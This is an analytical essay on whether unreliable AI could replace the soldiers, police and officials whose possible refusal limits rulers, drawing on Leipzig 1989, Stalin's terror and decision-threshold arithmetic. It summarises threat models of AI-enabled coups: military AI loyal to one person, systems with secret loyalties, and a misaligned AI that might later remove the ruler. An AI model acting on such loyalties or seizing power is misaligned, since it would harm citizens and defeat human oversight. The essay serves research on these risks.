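# How reliable AI must be to replace the people who enforce power

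## What is the refusal check, and why does AI reliability matter to it?

The refusal check is the limit on a ruler's power that comes from needing people to carry out orders, since those people may refuse. A president or dictator who wants to clear a square or arrest an opponent depends on enforcers, including soldiers, police officers, prison guards and the officials who decide whether a family gets its benefits. Any of them can refuse, work slowly or fail to turn up. If machines could do the same jobs, the ruler might not need these people's cooperation. Whether he would gain from replacing them depends on how reliable the machines are and how reliable the people were to begin with.

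Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, describe two ways in which a security apparatus (the police, intelligence services and military) ties a government to the people it governs. The government cannot antagonise the apparatus too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population that staffs it, because the apparatus can overthrow the government or let someone else do so. The apparatus, or individual officers within it, can also use discretion over particular orders. This is true of totalitarian states too, because they still need people to staff their secret police. Kulveit and colleagues cite countries that live on oil revenue as a hint of what happens when a state stops needing people. The governments of these countries need taxpayers less and become more independent of their citizens.

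Refusal can be open or covert. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a post from the AI strategy research institute Forethought, counts officials and soldiers who "slow-roll" unlawful orders as well as those who reject them outright. Its example of outright refusal is South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis and, according to the post, probably prevented something worse.

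Refusal also depends heavily on what each enforcer expects the others to do. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, summarises the political scientist Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which argues that soldiers in a crisis mostly want to end up on the winning side. An officer who hates the regime may still obey it because he expects his colleagues to obey and to arrest him if he does not. Once he expects them to stop, he loses these reasons to obey, so refusal can emerge in a single evening after decades without it.

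### Leipzig, 9 October 1989

On 8 October 1989 Erich Honecker, who led East Germany's ruling Socialist Unity Party, instructed its district secretaries to stop any further "riots" before they began. His minister for state security put the Stasi, the secret police, on full standby and told its staff to keep their service weapons on them. *Mit polizeilichen Mitteln ist dieser Erscheinung nicht mehr zu begegnen* (1999; roughly, "Police methods can no longer deal with this"), by the historian Hans-Hermann Hertle, describes the state's plan for the next day's protest march in Leipzig. About 8,000 police, Stasi, army and workplace militia personnel were to keep a march from forming. If one formed anyway, they were to split it, encircle the pieces and arrest the ringleaders.

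The police had expected up to 50,000 demonstrators, and more than 70,000 came. At 6.35 p.m. the Leipzig police chief got the interior minister's agreement to switch from attacking the march to protecting his own men. Helmut Hackenberg, the district's acting party secretary, then ordered his forces to do nothing unless demonstrators attacked. Hackenberg had also called Egon Krenz, of the party leadership in Berlin, to ask whether to break up the march at the main station. By the time Krenz called back, the march had passed the station.

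Part of the force had already dropped out. Hertle reports that only one militia battalion appeared at full strength and that five militia companies had between 40.2 and 58.3 per cent of their members present. The missing members had stayed at home or changed sides.

Accounts differ on who made the decision. *October 9, 1989*, a short history by the local museum Runde Ecke Leipzig, says the acting secretary revoked the order on his own authority because he could not reach Honecker by telephone. *9 October in Leipzig* says the forces received no order from Berlin to intervene and withdrew. Accounts also differ on why the decision was made. Hertle holds that the size of the crowd broke the will to act. Bierbach (2019), in *The peaceful protest that brought down East Germany*, adds that the forces had prepared for a violent protest and did not know how to respond to a peaceful one. She also describes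 an appeal for calm by six prominent citizens, three of them local party officials who had not cleared it with their superiors in Berlin.

These accounts describe militiamen who did not come, a commander who asked permission to stop, and local officials who acted without waiting for the capital. None describes a unit disobeying an order to fire, and the refusal check probably works more like these cases than like open mutiny.

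Machines would not have stayed at home, and enough of them might have been able to deal with a crowd of 70,000. Their reliability would have determined whether they could tell a marcher with a candle from a rioter in the dark and avoid starting a massacre that nobody had ordered.

### The claim that AI could remove the check

A leader has to earn and keep the loyalty of human personnel. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, warns that an AI workforce could instead be loyal to one person from the start.

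The argument runs in steps. Military competition, the search for efficiency and leaders' own wish for control push armies and governments to automate. A head of state who is already commander-in-chief has a respectable reason to insist that the new systems follow his commands. When he later gives an order that human soldiers would have balked at, nobody in the chain is left to balk. (The paper also covers systems with secret loyalties, and small groups with exclusive access to powerful AI.)

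A coup would not require full automation. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening. In the AXRP interview, Davidson roughly estimates that it would be enough for 10 per cent of the machines to be loyal to the plotter if the other 90 per cent defaulted to inaction in a constitutional crisis. He suggests that sufficiently powerful AI could also help after a coup, by replacing the people whose cooperation a military government lacks. He mentions one such government in Ghana that eventually handed power back because too much of society was dissatisfied with its rule.

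All of this rests on the paper's strong assumption that AI will surpass top human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and public administration, and will be able to run robots that can replace human soldiers completely. Forethought says its risk factors depend on AI much more advanced than what existed in April 2025, and that full automation will not happen overnight. Until then, possibly for a long time, rulers will have machines that can do some of an enforcer's work but get some of it wrong. The paper leaves most questions about this period open.

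*Gradual Disempowerment* argues that people lose influence step by step wherever machines become the more competitive choice, even without a sudden jump in AI ability. Kulveit and colleagues list greater predictability and control among the attractions for states, because AI officials, "if successfully controlled", do not build independent power bases, take bribes or defy authority out of conviction. These benefits depend heavily on that condition. A system that never defies an order but regularly arrests the wrong man is predictable in its obedience but not in its results.

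### Capability and reliability

Capability is the best a system can do, while reliability is how dependably it does what it is meant to do. A drone that has once followed a suspect through a crowded market has shown that it can, but a commander who might dismiss his surveillance team needs to know how often it would succeed in a thousand attempts.

The most familiar part of reliability is the error rate, the share of attempts that go wrong. Enforcement has two kinds of error. A false positive is action against someone the ruler would not consider a target, and a false negative is a failure to act against someone the ruler would. Neither term implies anything about who deserves arrest. In Leipzig, seizing a commuter on his way to the station would have been a false positive, and letting an organiser walk past would have been a false negative. A single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between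 the two, which matters because false positives make enemies of bystanders while false negatives leave existing enemies at large.

Consistency means getting the same result each time a task is repeated. Suppose two systems each succeed in 90 per cent of their attempts at a set of 100 tasks. The first always succeeds at the same 90 tasks and fails the other ten, while the second has a one in ten chance of failing on any attempt at any task. If each system attempts every task ten times, the first will complete 90 tasks without a failure and the second about 35, because 0.9 to the tenth power is roughly 0.35. The ruler can sensibly divide the work only with the first system, by giving it those 90 tasks and keeping people for the other ten.

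Two further properties, robustness and predictability, are harder to measure with a test score. A robust system keeps performing well when conditions change or when someone tries to make it fail. Such attempts are more common in enforcement than in most work, because the people it targets have good reason to learn what makes the system fail. A predictable system fails in ways an operator can foresee, and it signals when an answer is doubtful. A human can then review the doubtful cases, whereas the operator discovers errors made with full confidence only afterwards.

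The reliability threshold for a task is the lowest reliability at which using a machine serves a ruler better than the available alternative. The alternative is usually a person, and people make mistakes and sometimes desert, so the threshold need not be perfection, or even human accuracy. A ruler who fears his own army might well prefer a machine that shoots less accurately than a soldier but cannot desert.

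Machine error is still a poor replacement for human refusal, even where it limits the ruler just as much. People tend to refuse because of what the order is. The Leipzig militiamen who stayed away seem to have done so because of what they thought they might be ordered to do that evening. A faulty recognition system will misidentify people whether the order is lawful or monstrous. Its errors may make repression harder, which can deter a ruler, but they offer no particular protection against the worst orders.

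### Will unreliability hold substitution back?

Substitution means replacing human enforcers with AI systems, wholly or in part. There are three broad views of how much AI's unreliability hinders it.

One view is that reliability limits how soon AI can replace the people who enforce power, and that it improves slowly. A system that does well in demonstrations will meet rare and strange situations once deployed. As engineers fix the common failures, those that remain are rarer and harder to find. A single failure by an armed machine may be irreversible, and may harm the ruler's own side. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has said that frontier AI is too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons. On this view, the refusal check will last for many years after the first impressive machines appear. The weak point of this view is its assumption that institutions will wait for AI to become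 reliable. Forethought also expects militaries to be cautious by default, but warns that in a crisis they might see fielding poorly vetted systems as the lesser evil.

Others expect AI to become more reliable as it becomes more capable, until reliability is no longer a separate question. Many failures happen because a system has misread its situation, and a more capable system should misread fewer situations, check its own work and notice when a case is unusual. *AI-Enabled Coups* fits this view best, since a machine that outperforms the best human administrators would presumably avoid basic mistakes such as losing files. If this view is right, unreliability affects only when the refusal check disappears. But AI may become more skilled without becoming harder to trick. In discussing safeguards against misuse, Forethought itself acknowledges that making AI systems robust against adversaries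 may be fundamentally difficult, as it was in 2025. This would be a problem both for people relying on those safeguards and for a dictator relying on robot police.

The remaining view is that coercion may not need much accuracy. A government can frighten people without arresting the right ones every time, and those it arrests wrongly may have no court to complain to. Existing tools may therefore already be reliable enough for some tasks. The objection is that fear controls behaviour by connecting punishment to conduct. If people who keep quiet are punished as often as those who resist, keeping quiet does not make them safer. How much error it takes to break that connection is an empirical question.

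These views conflict less than they appear to, because "enforcement" covers many jobs. It is quite possible that coercion can already tolerate AI errors in drawing up watch lists, while unreliability is still the obstacle to putting armed robots among a crowd. The disagreement is most serious over the forces that hold a capital city. If Davidson's figure of 10 per cent is anywhere near right, a ruler needs only a modest number of machines there, but they have to work when they are needed.

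All three views assume that the machine obeys, but it might not, and its developers could intend that. Forethought's policy post discusses "law-following AI", which is trained to follow the law and not just instructions. The coup paper similarly recommends that military AI robustly refuse illegal orders, and raises the idea of a ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens. Such machines would preserve a refusal check, but it would depend on the rules in their training and whoever wrote those rules, instead of on the consciences of thousands of people. Greater reliability would then hinder a lawless ruler, because the machines would refuse his illegal orders more consistently.

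Getting AI to refuse illegal orders is hard. Forethought reports that in 2025 developers built military AI only to follow instructions and left legality to the human operators. Officers may not trust a machine to judge the law, especially in a constitutional crisis, when the authorities disagree about what the law is. In one of the paper's scenarios, robot soldiers are trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without being taught which comes first, and in some circumstances they obey his illegal orders.

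An AI with its own aims could also disobey. Davidson says in the AXRP interview that a president who knew his AI was misaligned, meaning it did not really share the goals he had set for it, would be unwise to give it a robot army. But he might wrongly believe it was loyal. His coup could then succeed, and the AI could later remove him.

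## How much error can an enforcement task bear?

A tool that wrongly flags one harmless person in a hundred might be accurate enough to draw up a watch list but far too inaccurate to choose whom to shoot. The error rate is the same, but shooting a harmless person harms the ruler more than watching one. Doctors, judges and software engineers also act on uncertain evidence, and the rule they have worked out for doing so applies equally well to a secret police force.

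### When to act on a flag

Suppose a tool flags someone as an opponent, and p is the probability that the flag is right. If the ruler acts, there is a 1 − p chance of a false positive, which costs him C_FP. If he does nothing, there is a p chance of a false negative, which costs him C_FN. Acting is cheaper on average when (1 − p) × C_FP is less than p × C_FN, which rearranges to:

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

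The threshold for acting depends only on how bad one mistake is relative to the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* applies the same reasoning to trials. If convicting an innocent person is nine times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 0.9. In a civil case, where the two mistakes may be equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. A ruler may well weigh the mistakes the opposite way. If he thinks missing an opponent is nine times as bad as a wrongful arrest, he should arrest anyone whose probability of being an opponent is above 0.1, even though almost nine in ten of his arrests could then be mistakes.

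Engineers can build a tool to treat some errors as worse than others. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, a paper on machine learning, proves how to change the mix of training examples so that an ordinary learning method accounts for unequal penalties. It also argues that changing the mix has little effect on some standard methods. It is simpler to train the tool as usual and then move the cut-off at which somebody acts. A ruler could therefore buy a tool designed for a cautious court and run it at a much lower cut-off.

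Each of the two costs has to be measured against the correct decision, which has consequences of its own. *The threshold model revisited* describes a classic medical version by Pauker and Kassirer that gives a value to each of four outcomes: treating or not treating a sick patient, and treating or not treating a healthy one. For a ruler, C_FP is how much worse off he is after seizing a harmless person than after leaving that person alone. C_FN is how much worse off he is after leaving a real opponent free than after seizing him. Holding a real opponent takes a cell and guards, and may turn him into a martyr, so C_FN can be smaller than it looks. If arresting a popular dissident would hurt the ruler more than ignoring him, the arrest is a bad idea even when the ruler is certain that the dissident opposes him.

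A court treats harm to an innocent defendant as bad in itself, but a ruler who cares only about staying in power counts it only as far as it affects him. *Dictators, Repression and the Median Citizen* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2007) presents an economic model of Stalin's terror in which the dictator bears a cost for each person he "eliminates" by execution, imprisonment or exile. That cost is described as the physical cost of the elimination or the loss of a worker, and the victim's suffering is not included. In practice, the suffering may still affect the dictator, for instance if it angers the victim's family, leads an official to stop cooperating or prompts a foreign government to impose sanctions. It affects him more where courts and newspapers are free. One government could therefore reasonably find a tool unusable while another found the same tool, with the same error rate, excellent.

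### A country of ten million

A ruler has 10,000 real opponents in a country of 10 million people. His tool finds 90 per cent of them, or 9,000 people. It also wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other 9,990,000 people, or 99,900. Its precision, the share of flagged people who are real opponents, is 9,000 out of 108,900, or 8.3 per cent.

A ruler who counts a miss as nine times worse than a wrongful arrest needs a precision of at least 10 per cent. These flags fall short of that, so he should not arrest people based on them. Adding up the losses gives the same answer, counting 1 for a wrongful arrest and 9 for a miss. If he arrests everyone on the list, he loses 99,900 from wrongful arrests and 9,000 from the 1,000 opponents the tool missed, for a total of 108,900. If he arrests no one, he misses all 10,000 opponents and loses 90,000.

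For the tool to be worth using, wrong flags must fall to 81,000, a false positive rate of about 0.81 per cent. A ruler who weighs the two errors equally can accept only 9,000 wrong flags, or about 0.09 per cent. One who uses the criminal court's threshold of 0.9 can accept only 1,000, or about 0.01 per cent. Finding more of the opponents would hardly help, because nearly all the tool's errors come from the huge number of people who are not opponents. Even if it found every opponent, its precision would rise only to 9.1 per cent.

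How often a ruler makes each kind of error is easy to confuse with how bad he thinks each one is. At a false positive rate of 0.81 per cent, he makes about 81 wrongful arrests for each opponent he misses, although he thinks a miss is only nine times as bad, so his tally of wrongful arrests is a poor guide to how he values them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the same warning about courts. A threshold of 0.9 does not guarantee nine false acquittals for each false conviction, since the numbers also depend on how strong the cases are. *Burden of Proof*, an article in the *Yale Law Journal*, objects to setting thresholds by error ratios at all. It argues that it would be absurd for doctors to decide how many sick people should go untreated to spare one healthy person the side effects. Doctors should instead weigh how likely the illness is and how much the treatment helps and harms.

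So far the tool gives only a yes or a no, so everyone on the list has the same 8.3 per cent chance of being an opponent. Many tools give a score instead, which can make a list useful even when its average precision is too low. Suppose the 9,000 people with the highest scores include 4,500 real opponents. Precision is then 50 per cent in this group and 4.5 per cent in the rest of the list. A ruler who needs at least 10 per cent precision can reach it by arresting only the high scorers. This works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning, for example, that about half the people with a score of 50 per cent are opponents.

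The base rate, or the share of real opponents in the population, matters as much as the tool. If there were 100,000 opponents instead of 10,000, the same tool would have a precision of nearly 48 per cent. A mediocre tool is therefore more precise for a ruler with many enemies than for one with few. A ruler who believes he has 100,000 opponents when he has 10,000 will think that about half his arrests are correct, when more than nine in ten are wrong.

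Critics of counterterrorism have long used this arithmetic. epicenter.works' *An Explainer on the Base Rate Fallacy and PNR*, which is about airline passenger records, gives the example of a million people, 100 of whom are terrorists. A system that is right 99 per cent of the time flags 99 of the terrorists and 9,999 other people, so only about 1 per cent of those flagged are terrorists. *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists* (2008), by the National Research Council, an American scientific advisory body, says that data mining works well against fraud because companies apply it to highly structured databases and improve it through constant use, whereas the problems of counterterrorism analysts are "vastly more difficult". The council concluded that automated identification of terrorists was "neither feasible as an objective nor desirable as a goal", as quoted by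 the technology blog The Noisy Channel (2008).

That was a judgement on the technology of 2008, and better tools can reduce false positives. A dictator's task is also easier because his targets are usually a wider group than terrorists, and so less rare. But the difficulty with learning remains. A bank finds out which payments were fraudulent when its customers complain, whereas secret police who beat a confession out of everyone they arrest never find out which flags were wrong, so they can't measure p and have no reliable data to train a better tool on.

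In testimony to the US Senate, Taipale (2007) replied that many critics who cited false positives fundamentally misunderstood how data mining could be used in counterterrorism. This is partly right, since an agency doesn't have to arrest everyone a tool flags and can instead use the flag to decide whom to look at next. If a second, independent check kept 90 per cent of the real opponents on the ruler's list and 10 per cent of the others, 8,100 opponents and 9,990 other people would remain, and the precision would be about 45 per cent. The second check would improve precision much less if it made the same mistakes as the first.

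The rule compares acting on a flag with doing nothing, but a ruler considering substitution also has to compare the tool with the people it would replace. If his informers find as many opponents as the tool does but are right only 5 per cent of the time, the tool would pass the reliability threshold for replacing them, because it is right 8.3 per cent of the time. The ruler might still do better by arresting nobody on either kind of tip.

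### Six tasks

The costs of error vary greatly between one enforcement job and another. The entries below are judgements from how each job works, not measurements.

| Task | Who pays for errors | Can errors be reversed? | Time for correction | Effect of correlated failure | What matters most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watching and flagging | The ruler, in staff time; the person watched, in privacy | Yes, until someone acts on the flag | Days to months | Blindness to a whole group, or a flood of wrong flags | Few false negatives |
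| Administrative sanctions, such as stopped payments | The household first; the state later, in appeals and lost trust | The money, yes; eviction or illness, often not | Weeks to months | Thousands of families with one shared grievance | Consistency |
| Detention | The detainee and family; the ruler, in cells, guards and anger | Partly, by release | Hours to weeks | Cells full of the wrong people | Precision |
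| Crowd control | Bystanders and the forces present; the ruler, if the crowd grows | A wrong retreat, sometimes; a shooting, no | Seconds to minutes | A whole line fires or freezes in public | Robustness to unfamiliar conditions |
| Lethal targeting | The dead and their relatives; the ruler, if they matter to him | No | Seconds before firing, none after | Many deaths before anyone stops the system | Predictability, especially holding fire when in doubt |
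| Guarding the ruler or key sites in a coup | The ruler himself | Rarely | Minutes to hours | Loss of power in one evening | Robustness to sabotage |

Surveillance can bear the most error. A false positive wastes some attention, and *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) argues that AI dramatically reduces the cost and labour of sustaining large-scale surveillance. If missing a real target is a hundred times as bad for the ruler as watching someone needlessly, he should watch anyone with more than about a 1 per cent chance of being a real target. The tool in the example easily meets that threshold, and would still meet it with a false positive rate of 9 per cent. A list can therefore be accurate enough for surveillance but not for arrests. Misses are the more serious problem in surveillance, because somebody may recheck a person on the list but has no reason to recheck anyone left off it.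 A fault that hides everyone who speaks a particular dialect could go unnoticed for years.

A benefits system makes a decision about every household every month, so even a low error rate can affect many people, although wrongly stopping a payment seems mild by comparison and an official can pay the money back. Suppose the system wrongly cuts off 0.1 per cent of a million households each month. If it always makes the same mistakes, it harms 1,000 households, and correcting those cases solves the problem. If the errors fall at random at the same rate, about 11,900 different households will lose at least one payment over a year. Consistency can also do harm, because a mistake in the rules hits every family in the same position at once, though these families can find each other and complain together.

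With detention, errors begin to harm the ruler in ways he notices. Each wrong arrest takes up a cell and removes a worker, and the detainee's relatives know exactly what happened. Quick release can limit the damage. Police who check a detainee's identity on the first evening can use a less precise machine, because they can treat its flag as a reason to ask questions. If they hold people for months without review, they are in effect treating the flag as a verdict.

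Crowd control leaves little time for any of this. In Leipzig, the party leadership in Berlin called back too late. The decision also concerns the crowd as much as the individuals in it. A false positive might mean firing on a peaceful march, and a false negative might mean standing by while a march becomes an uprising. Machines that performed well in riot exercises could be as unready for a peaceful march as the Leipzig forces were, so their average score in exercises is weak evidence of how they would behave at a real one.

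How accurate lethal targeting must be for a ruler depends on how much its mistakes harm him. A court would be right to demand the highest standard for killing because it is irreversible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a more serious charge may call for a higher threshold if a mistaken decision against the defendant does more harm. But a ruler may suffer less from a mistaken strike on poor villagers in a remote province than from the wrongful arrest of a well-connected lawyer in the capital, so his threshold for that killing could be lower than for that arrest. His threshold rises sharply when the system might hit his own soldiers. Since nobody can correct a mistaken killing afterwards, the system's most useful property is the ability to recognise a doubtful case and hold fire while a person decides.

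The harms from error are most lopsided when machines guard the ruler during a coup. He suffers the consequences himself and could be killed. But guards that shoot at the slightest suspicion could also ruin him if a false positive led them to turn away the loyal brigade coming to save him.

Correlated failure matters more in a coup than anywhere else. Imagine ten robot units guarding ten sites, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing, and a ruler who survives if at least six of them hold. If the units fail independently, he loses about one time in 600. If they all run the same faulty software and fail together, he loses one time in ten. The error rate of each unit is 10 per cent in both cases, so a test of single units would not reveal the difference. (Human guards are not independent either.)

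A ruler can't learn the machines' failure rate from experience, because coups are rare. Exercises give weak evidence. A system that fails one time in ten still has about a 12 per cent chance of passing twenty in a row, and exercises don't include a plotter who has bribed the maintenance staff. Even if he needs only a few machines, they must not share a weakness that his enemies can find.

### Where the simple rule goes wrong

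The rule treats the harm to the ruler from a wrongful arrest and from a miss as fixed, but in repression both are likely to change as the arrests continue. The first thousand wrongful arrests may pass as isolated mistakes, but 99,900 are hard to hide. If each victim has 20 close relatives and friends, with no overlap, that is two million people, a fifth of the country. Suppose the harm from a wrongful arrest has doubled by then, from one-ninth of the harm from a miss to two-ninths. The precision the ruler needs rises from 10 to about 18 per cent, and the false positive rate he can accept falls from 0.81 to about 0.41 per cent. A tool that was accurate enough at the start of the campaign may therefore be too inaccurate to continue it.

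Wrongful arrests can also create opponents. If one in ten of the people wrongly arrested had a brother or friend who turned against the ruler as a result, the campaign in the example would create 9,990 new opponents while removing 9,000. *The threshold model revisited* separates the standard medical case, in which the probability of disease and the value of each outcome are independent, from cases in which they are not. Repression seems to be the second kind. Fear might have the opposite effect. If random arrests frightened everyone into silence, a false positive could benefit the ruler. C_FP would then be negative, and he would have no reason to want accuracy. Evidence on backlash is needed to determine which effect is larger.

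It also matters whom the errors hit. A false positive rate of 1 per cent in a loyal army of 100,000 produces 1,000 wrong flags, and the people flagged have weapons and colleagues. In Uganda in 1971 and Pakistan in 1999, moves against the army's leadership provoked coups that removed the ruler. This danger is a reason for a much higher threshold for soldiers than for students, but missing a disloyal general is also far more dangerous than missing a disloyal student. The threshold should therefore differ only if one of these harms grows proportionally more than the other. The Harris School of Public Policy (2025) reports that over half of the Soviet Union's high-ranking officers were under arrest at some point in the Great Terror of 1937–38. Stalin evidently did not regard senior rank as a reason for caution. A more cautious ruler could set his tool to skip soldiers and officials altogether,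 which would avoid the most harmful false positives but miss any plotters among them.

The ruler may not have the capacity to act on every flag. Suppose he has 20,000 prison places and a list of 108,900 people. If he picks from the list at random, he will catch about 1,650 real opponents. If he has scores that accurately reflect how likely each person is to be an opponent, and starts with the highest, he will catch about 5,000. Each wrong arrest takes up a place that could have held a real opponent, so scarcity raises the standard he should apply and makes ranking people more valuable. Staff to review doubtful cases are also scarce.

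Stalin's government hit this limit in its campaign against the "kulaks", peasants it classed as wealthy. Gregory and colleagues found that by May 1930 it had deported only 99,515 of a planned 154,000 families, mainly because transport and resettlement were expensive. AI can cheaply make the list of families much longer, but it doesn't provide the transport needed to deport them.

The official who decides may not be harmed by the same errors as the ruler. Soviet security officers had to meet "limits", numerical targets for executions, imprisonments and deportations, and their superiors judged them on the results. For an officer short of his target, a harmless peasant counted as much as a real enemy, so a false positive did him almost no harm. Replacing the officer with a machine would not solve this problem if its developers also rewarded it for reaching the number.

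A deeper problem is that the rule considers each person separately, while a ruler may care mainly about how many enemies remain overall. In Gregory and colleagues' model, the dictator can tolerate some enemies but falls if their share of the population exceeds a critical level. Suppose enemies make up 10 per cent of the population, the critical level is 5 per cent, and the secret police classify 90 per cent of people correctly. Half of those they label as enemies will then be harmless. Under the model's formula, the dictator must remove about 11 per cent of the population to be safe, which is more than the total number of enemies. With perfect information, he would have to remove only about 5 per cent.

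In this model, poor information can lead to more repression. *Rational dictators and the killing of innocents* (Gregory, Schröder and Sonin, 2011) concludes that a rational dictator with poor information will knowingly kill and imprison people who are not his enemies. Better information reduces the number of harmless people he needs to remove once he has chosen repression, but it also makes repression more attractive compared with holding elections. A more accurate tool could therefore spare many innocent people under a dictator who was going to carry out a purge anyway, but it could also lead another dictator to begin one.

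## How much error have campaigns of repression tolerated?

In 1930–32 and 1937–38, Soviet tribunals outside the ordinary courts had 715,272 people executed and sent 928,892 to camps for "counter-revolutionary" offences. Gregory and colleagues, who take these figures from official state security statistics, put the total at 1.5 per cent of the adult population. Nobody counted how many of the victims were harmless, but Gregory and colleagues find it hard to imagine that many posed even a future threat to Stalin.

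### Why a ruler might knowingly punish harmless people

Their model of the terror is a game in which the dictator moves first. He either holds elections or represses. If he represses, he chooses how many of the people his police have labelled as enemies to remove, and the remaining citizens then decide whether to revolt. A revolt succeeds if enemies make up more than a critical share, θ, of those who remain. This share is higher for a dictator with a firmer grip on the army and police. Before the repression, enemies are a share α of the population. The police label each person correctly with probability ρ, which is more than one half. The dictator knows θ, α and ρ but not who his enemies are.

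The precision of the labels, q, is ρα / (ρα + (1 − ρ)(1 − α)). If he removes a share m of the population, all of them labelled as enemies, the real enemies left are α − qm and the people left are 1 − m. He is safe once (α − qm) / (1 − m) has fallen to θ, so he has to remove:

m = (α − θ) / (q − θ)

Suppose, as in this model's earlier example, that enemies are 10 per cent of the population and the critical share is 5 per cent. The number of people he must remove grows quickly as his information gets worse.

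| Labels that are correct | Share of population removed | Harmless people removed, as a share of population |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5.3% | 0 |
| 90% | 11.1% | 5.6% |
| 80% | 19.4% | 13.4% |
| 70% | 32.1% | 25.5% |

A dictator with poor information therefore knowingly punishes harmless people, because that is the only way to catch enough enemies. Repression in this model can tolerate a lot of error, but only up to a point. In the example, once the police are right less than about 68 per cent of the time, too many enemies remain even if the dictator removes everyone they have labelled.

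To see how well the model fits Stalin, Gregory and colleagues compare three of his campaigns: the one against the "kulaks" from 1930, the "mass operations" of 1937–38 against political enemies of every sort, and the "national operations" against ethnic minorities, which began in 1937. Kulaks were fairly easy to identify because officials had records of who owned land and livestock. The 1937 targets were much vaguer, and far more people were executed or imprisoned, about 672,000 compared with 65,000 in the early months of 1930. The model predicts more victims when information is worse, but it also predicts that a more secure dictator removes fewer people, and Stalin was more secure in 1937 than in 1930. Gregory and colleagues answer that worse information and a larger number of perceived enemies probably outweighed his greater security. They may be right, but they cannot measure any of these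 three quantities, so the model could probably have explained the opposite result too.

In another version of the model, the police arrest people at random and convict those they label as enemies. The share convicted should rise as information worsens, and it did, from about a third of those arrested in 1930 to 85 per cent in 1937. But in this version the share stays below half if enemies are a minority and the police label people more accurately than chance. A conviction rate of 85 per cent suggests that the police had mostly decided who was guilty before arresting them, or were not trying to find out.

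The national operations support the paper's argument less well than it claims. It rates the information behind them as "extremely high quality", since internal passports recorded each person's nationality. But it also reports that in the Perm region the secret police arrested 4,142 people in the operation against Germans, of whom only 390 were German. Across the country, only a little over a third of those condemned in the German operation were Germans, according to the Hoover Institution's *The Great Terror*, a chapter from Jansen and Petrov's biography of the secret police chief Nikolai Ezhov. Clear records of nationality did not guarantee precision, partly because officials had reasons to widen the target and extended it to anyone with German connections.

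The model's emphasis changed between its two main versions. The 2006 working paper describes a dictator who "trims" his population much as a democratic politician courts the median voter, and it discusses at length why Soviet leaders rejected elections. The killing of harmless people is one of several results. Sonin (2008), in *The dictator's approach to electoral patterns*, singled out that result as a prediction that was far from obvious. The 2011 article includes it in the title, and the abstract does not mention elections. The claim also sounds stronger, although the evidence is still three campaigns under one dictator. In 2006, Gregory and colleagues wrote that three repressions in one country could at best be "consistent" with the model, whereas the 2011 abstract describes using the archives to "test" it.

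A more basic objection is that Stalin was simply paranoid. Harrison (2006), in *The Rational-Choice Dictator*, argues that a dictator can err by seeing plots that do not exist or by missing real ones, and that a cautious dictator will prefer the false alarms. He was replying to the historian Vincent Barnett, who held that such choices look rational only from a paranoid man's point of view. Harrison's answer is that rationality is a hypothesis from which to begin an enquiry. Both a calculating ruler and a paranoid one would accept many wrongful arrests. Given a more accurate tool, the calculating ruler would make fewer arrests, but the paranoid one might not believe the tool when it cleared somebody.

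### Order No. 00447

On 30 July 1937 Ezhov, the head of the NKVD, the Soviet secret police, issued the order that started the mass operations. The order, translated in *NKVD Order No. 00447 (English Translation)* (Orton, 2023), divided "former kulaks, criminals, and other anti-Soviet elements" into the most active, whom the NKVD was to shoot, and the rest, who would spend eight to ten years in camps or prisons. It set a number for each group in each region, totalling 75,950 executions and 193,000 camp or prison sentences. The operation was supposed to last four months.

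On paper these numbers were ceilings. Regional chiefs could not exceed them without Ezhov's approval, but they could apply for more, and the order expressly allowed them to do less. Few seem to have read it that way. At a meeting in Moscow that July, Ezhov had threatened chiefs who showed "operational inertness", according to the later testimony of one who attended. Another testified that the chiefs tried to outdo each other with the numbers they reported. (Both were speaking under arrest.)

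In each district an NKVD group collected compromising material, drew up a list of people to arrest and sent it to the regional chief for approval. The group then made the arrests and investigated "in a swift and simplified manner". Each file needed a warrant, a search record, an interrogation record and a short indictment. The file went to a troika, a panel that usually consisted of the regional NKVD chief, the party secretary and the prosecutor. Gregory and colleagues report that the troikas were supposed only to approve the sentence the group had recommended, not to try cases. Almost nothing in the procedure could catch a mistake.

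Death sentences then exceeded the initial limits. Western Siberia had permission for 5,000 executions, but by early October its troika had passed nearly 14,000 death sentences. Omsk began with a limit of 1,000. By 10 December it had condemned 11,050 people to death, and its NKVD chief wrote to Ezhov asking him to approve the 50 sentences above the latest limit. Files listed by the Bukovsky Archive (2017) show that in February 1938 the NKVD asked to raise Ukraine's quota by 30,000, and in May it asked for another 1,000 executions in Omsk.

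By November 1938 the troikas had condemned 767,397 people under the order, 386,798 of them to death. (Another table in Gregory and colleagues' paper gives a total of 672,331.) The executions were five times the original limit. But Moscow had raised the limits, and the total exceeded the raised limits by less than 2 per cent. The NKVD kept quite close to the number of people its superiors had approved, though it was very inaccurate in choosing them.

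The model leaves out any conflict between the dictator and his agents, so it matters who wanted the higher numbers. The Politburo, the party's ruling committee, formally approved 183,750 of the additional sentences. About 300,000 more had only the NKVD's approval. Gregory and colleagues cannot tell how high up that approval went, but they doubt the result could have been totally contrary to Stalin's directions. According to the Hoover Institution chapter, Stalin most likely approved these too, by notes on incoming requests or by word of mouth. He personally let Omsk raise its execution limit from 1,000 to 8,000.

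The leadership knew that the campaign would hit harmless people. Ezhov told his officials that shooting an extra thousand would be no "big deal". Stalin announced that a citizen's report on suspected enemies was worth having even if it was right only 5 per cent of the time. He applied the same figure to killing party members, in a remark that Gregory and colleagues quote from the historian Jörg Baberowski. If 5 per cent was literally his threshold for acting, Stalin thought missing an enemy was 19 times as bad as killing a harmless person. But the figure was rhetorical, and the real precision could have been lower.

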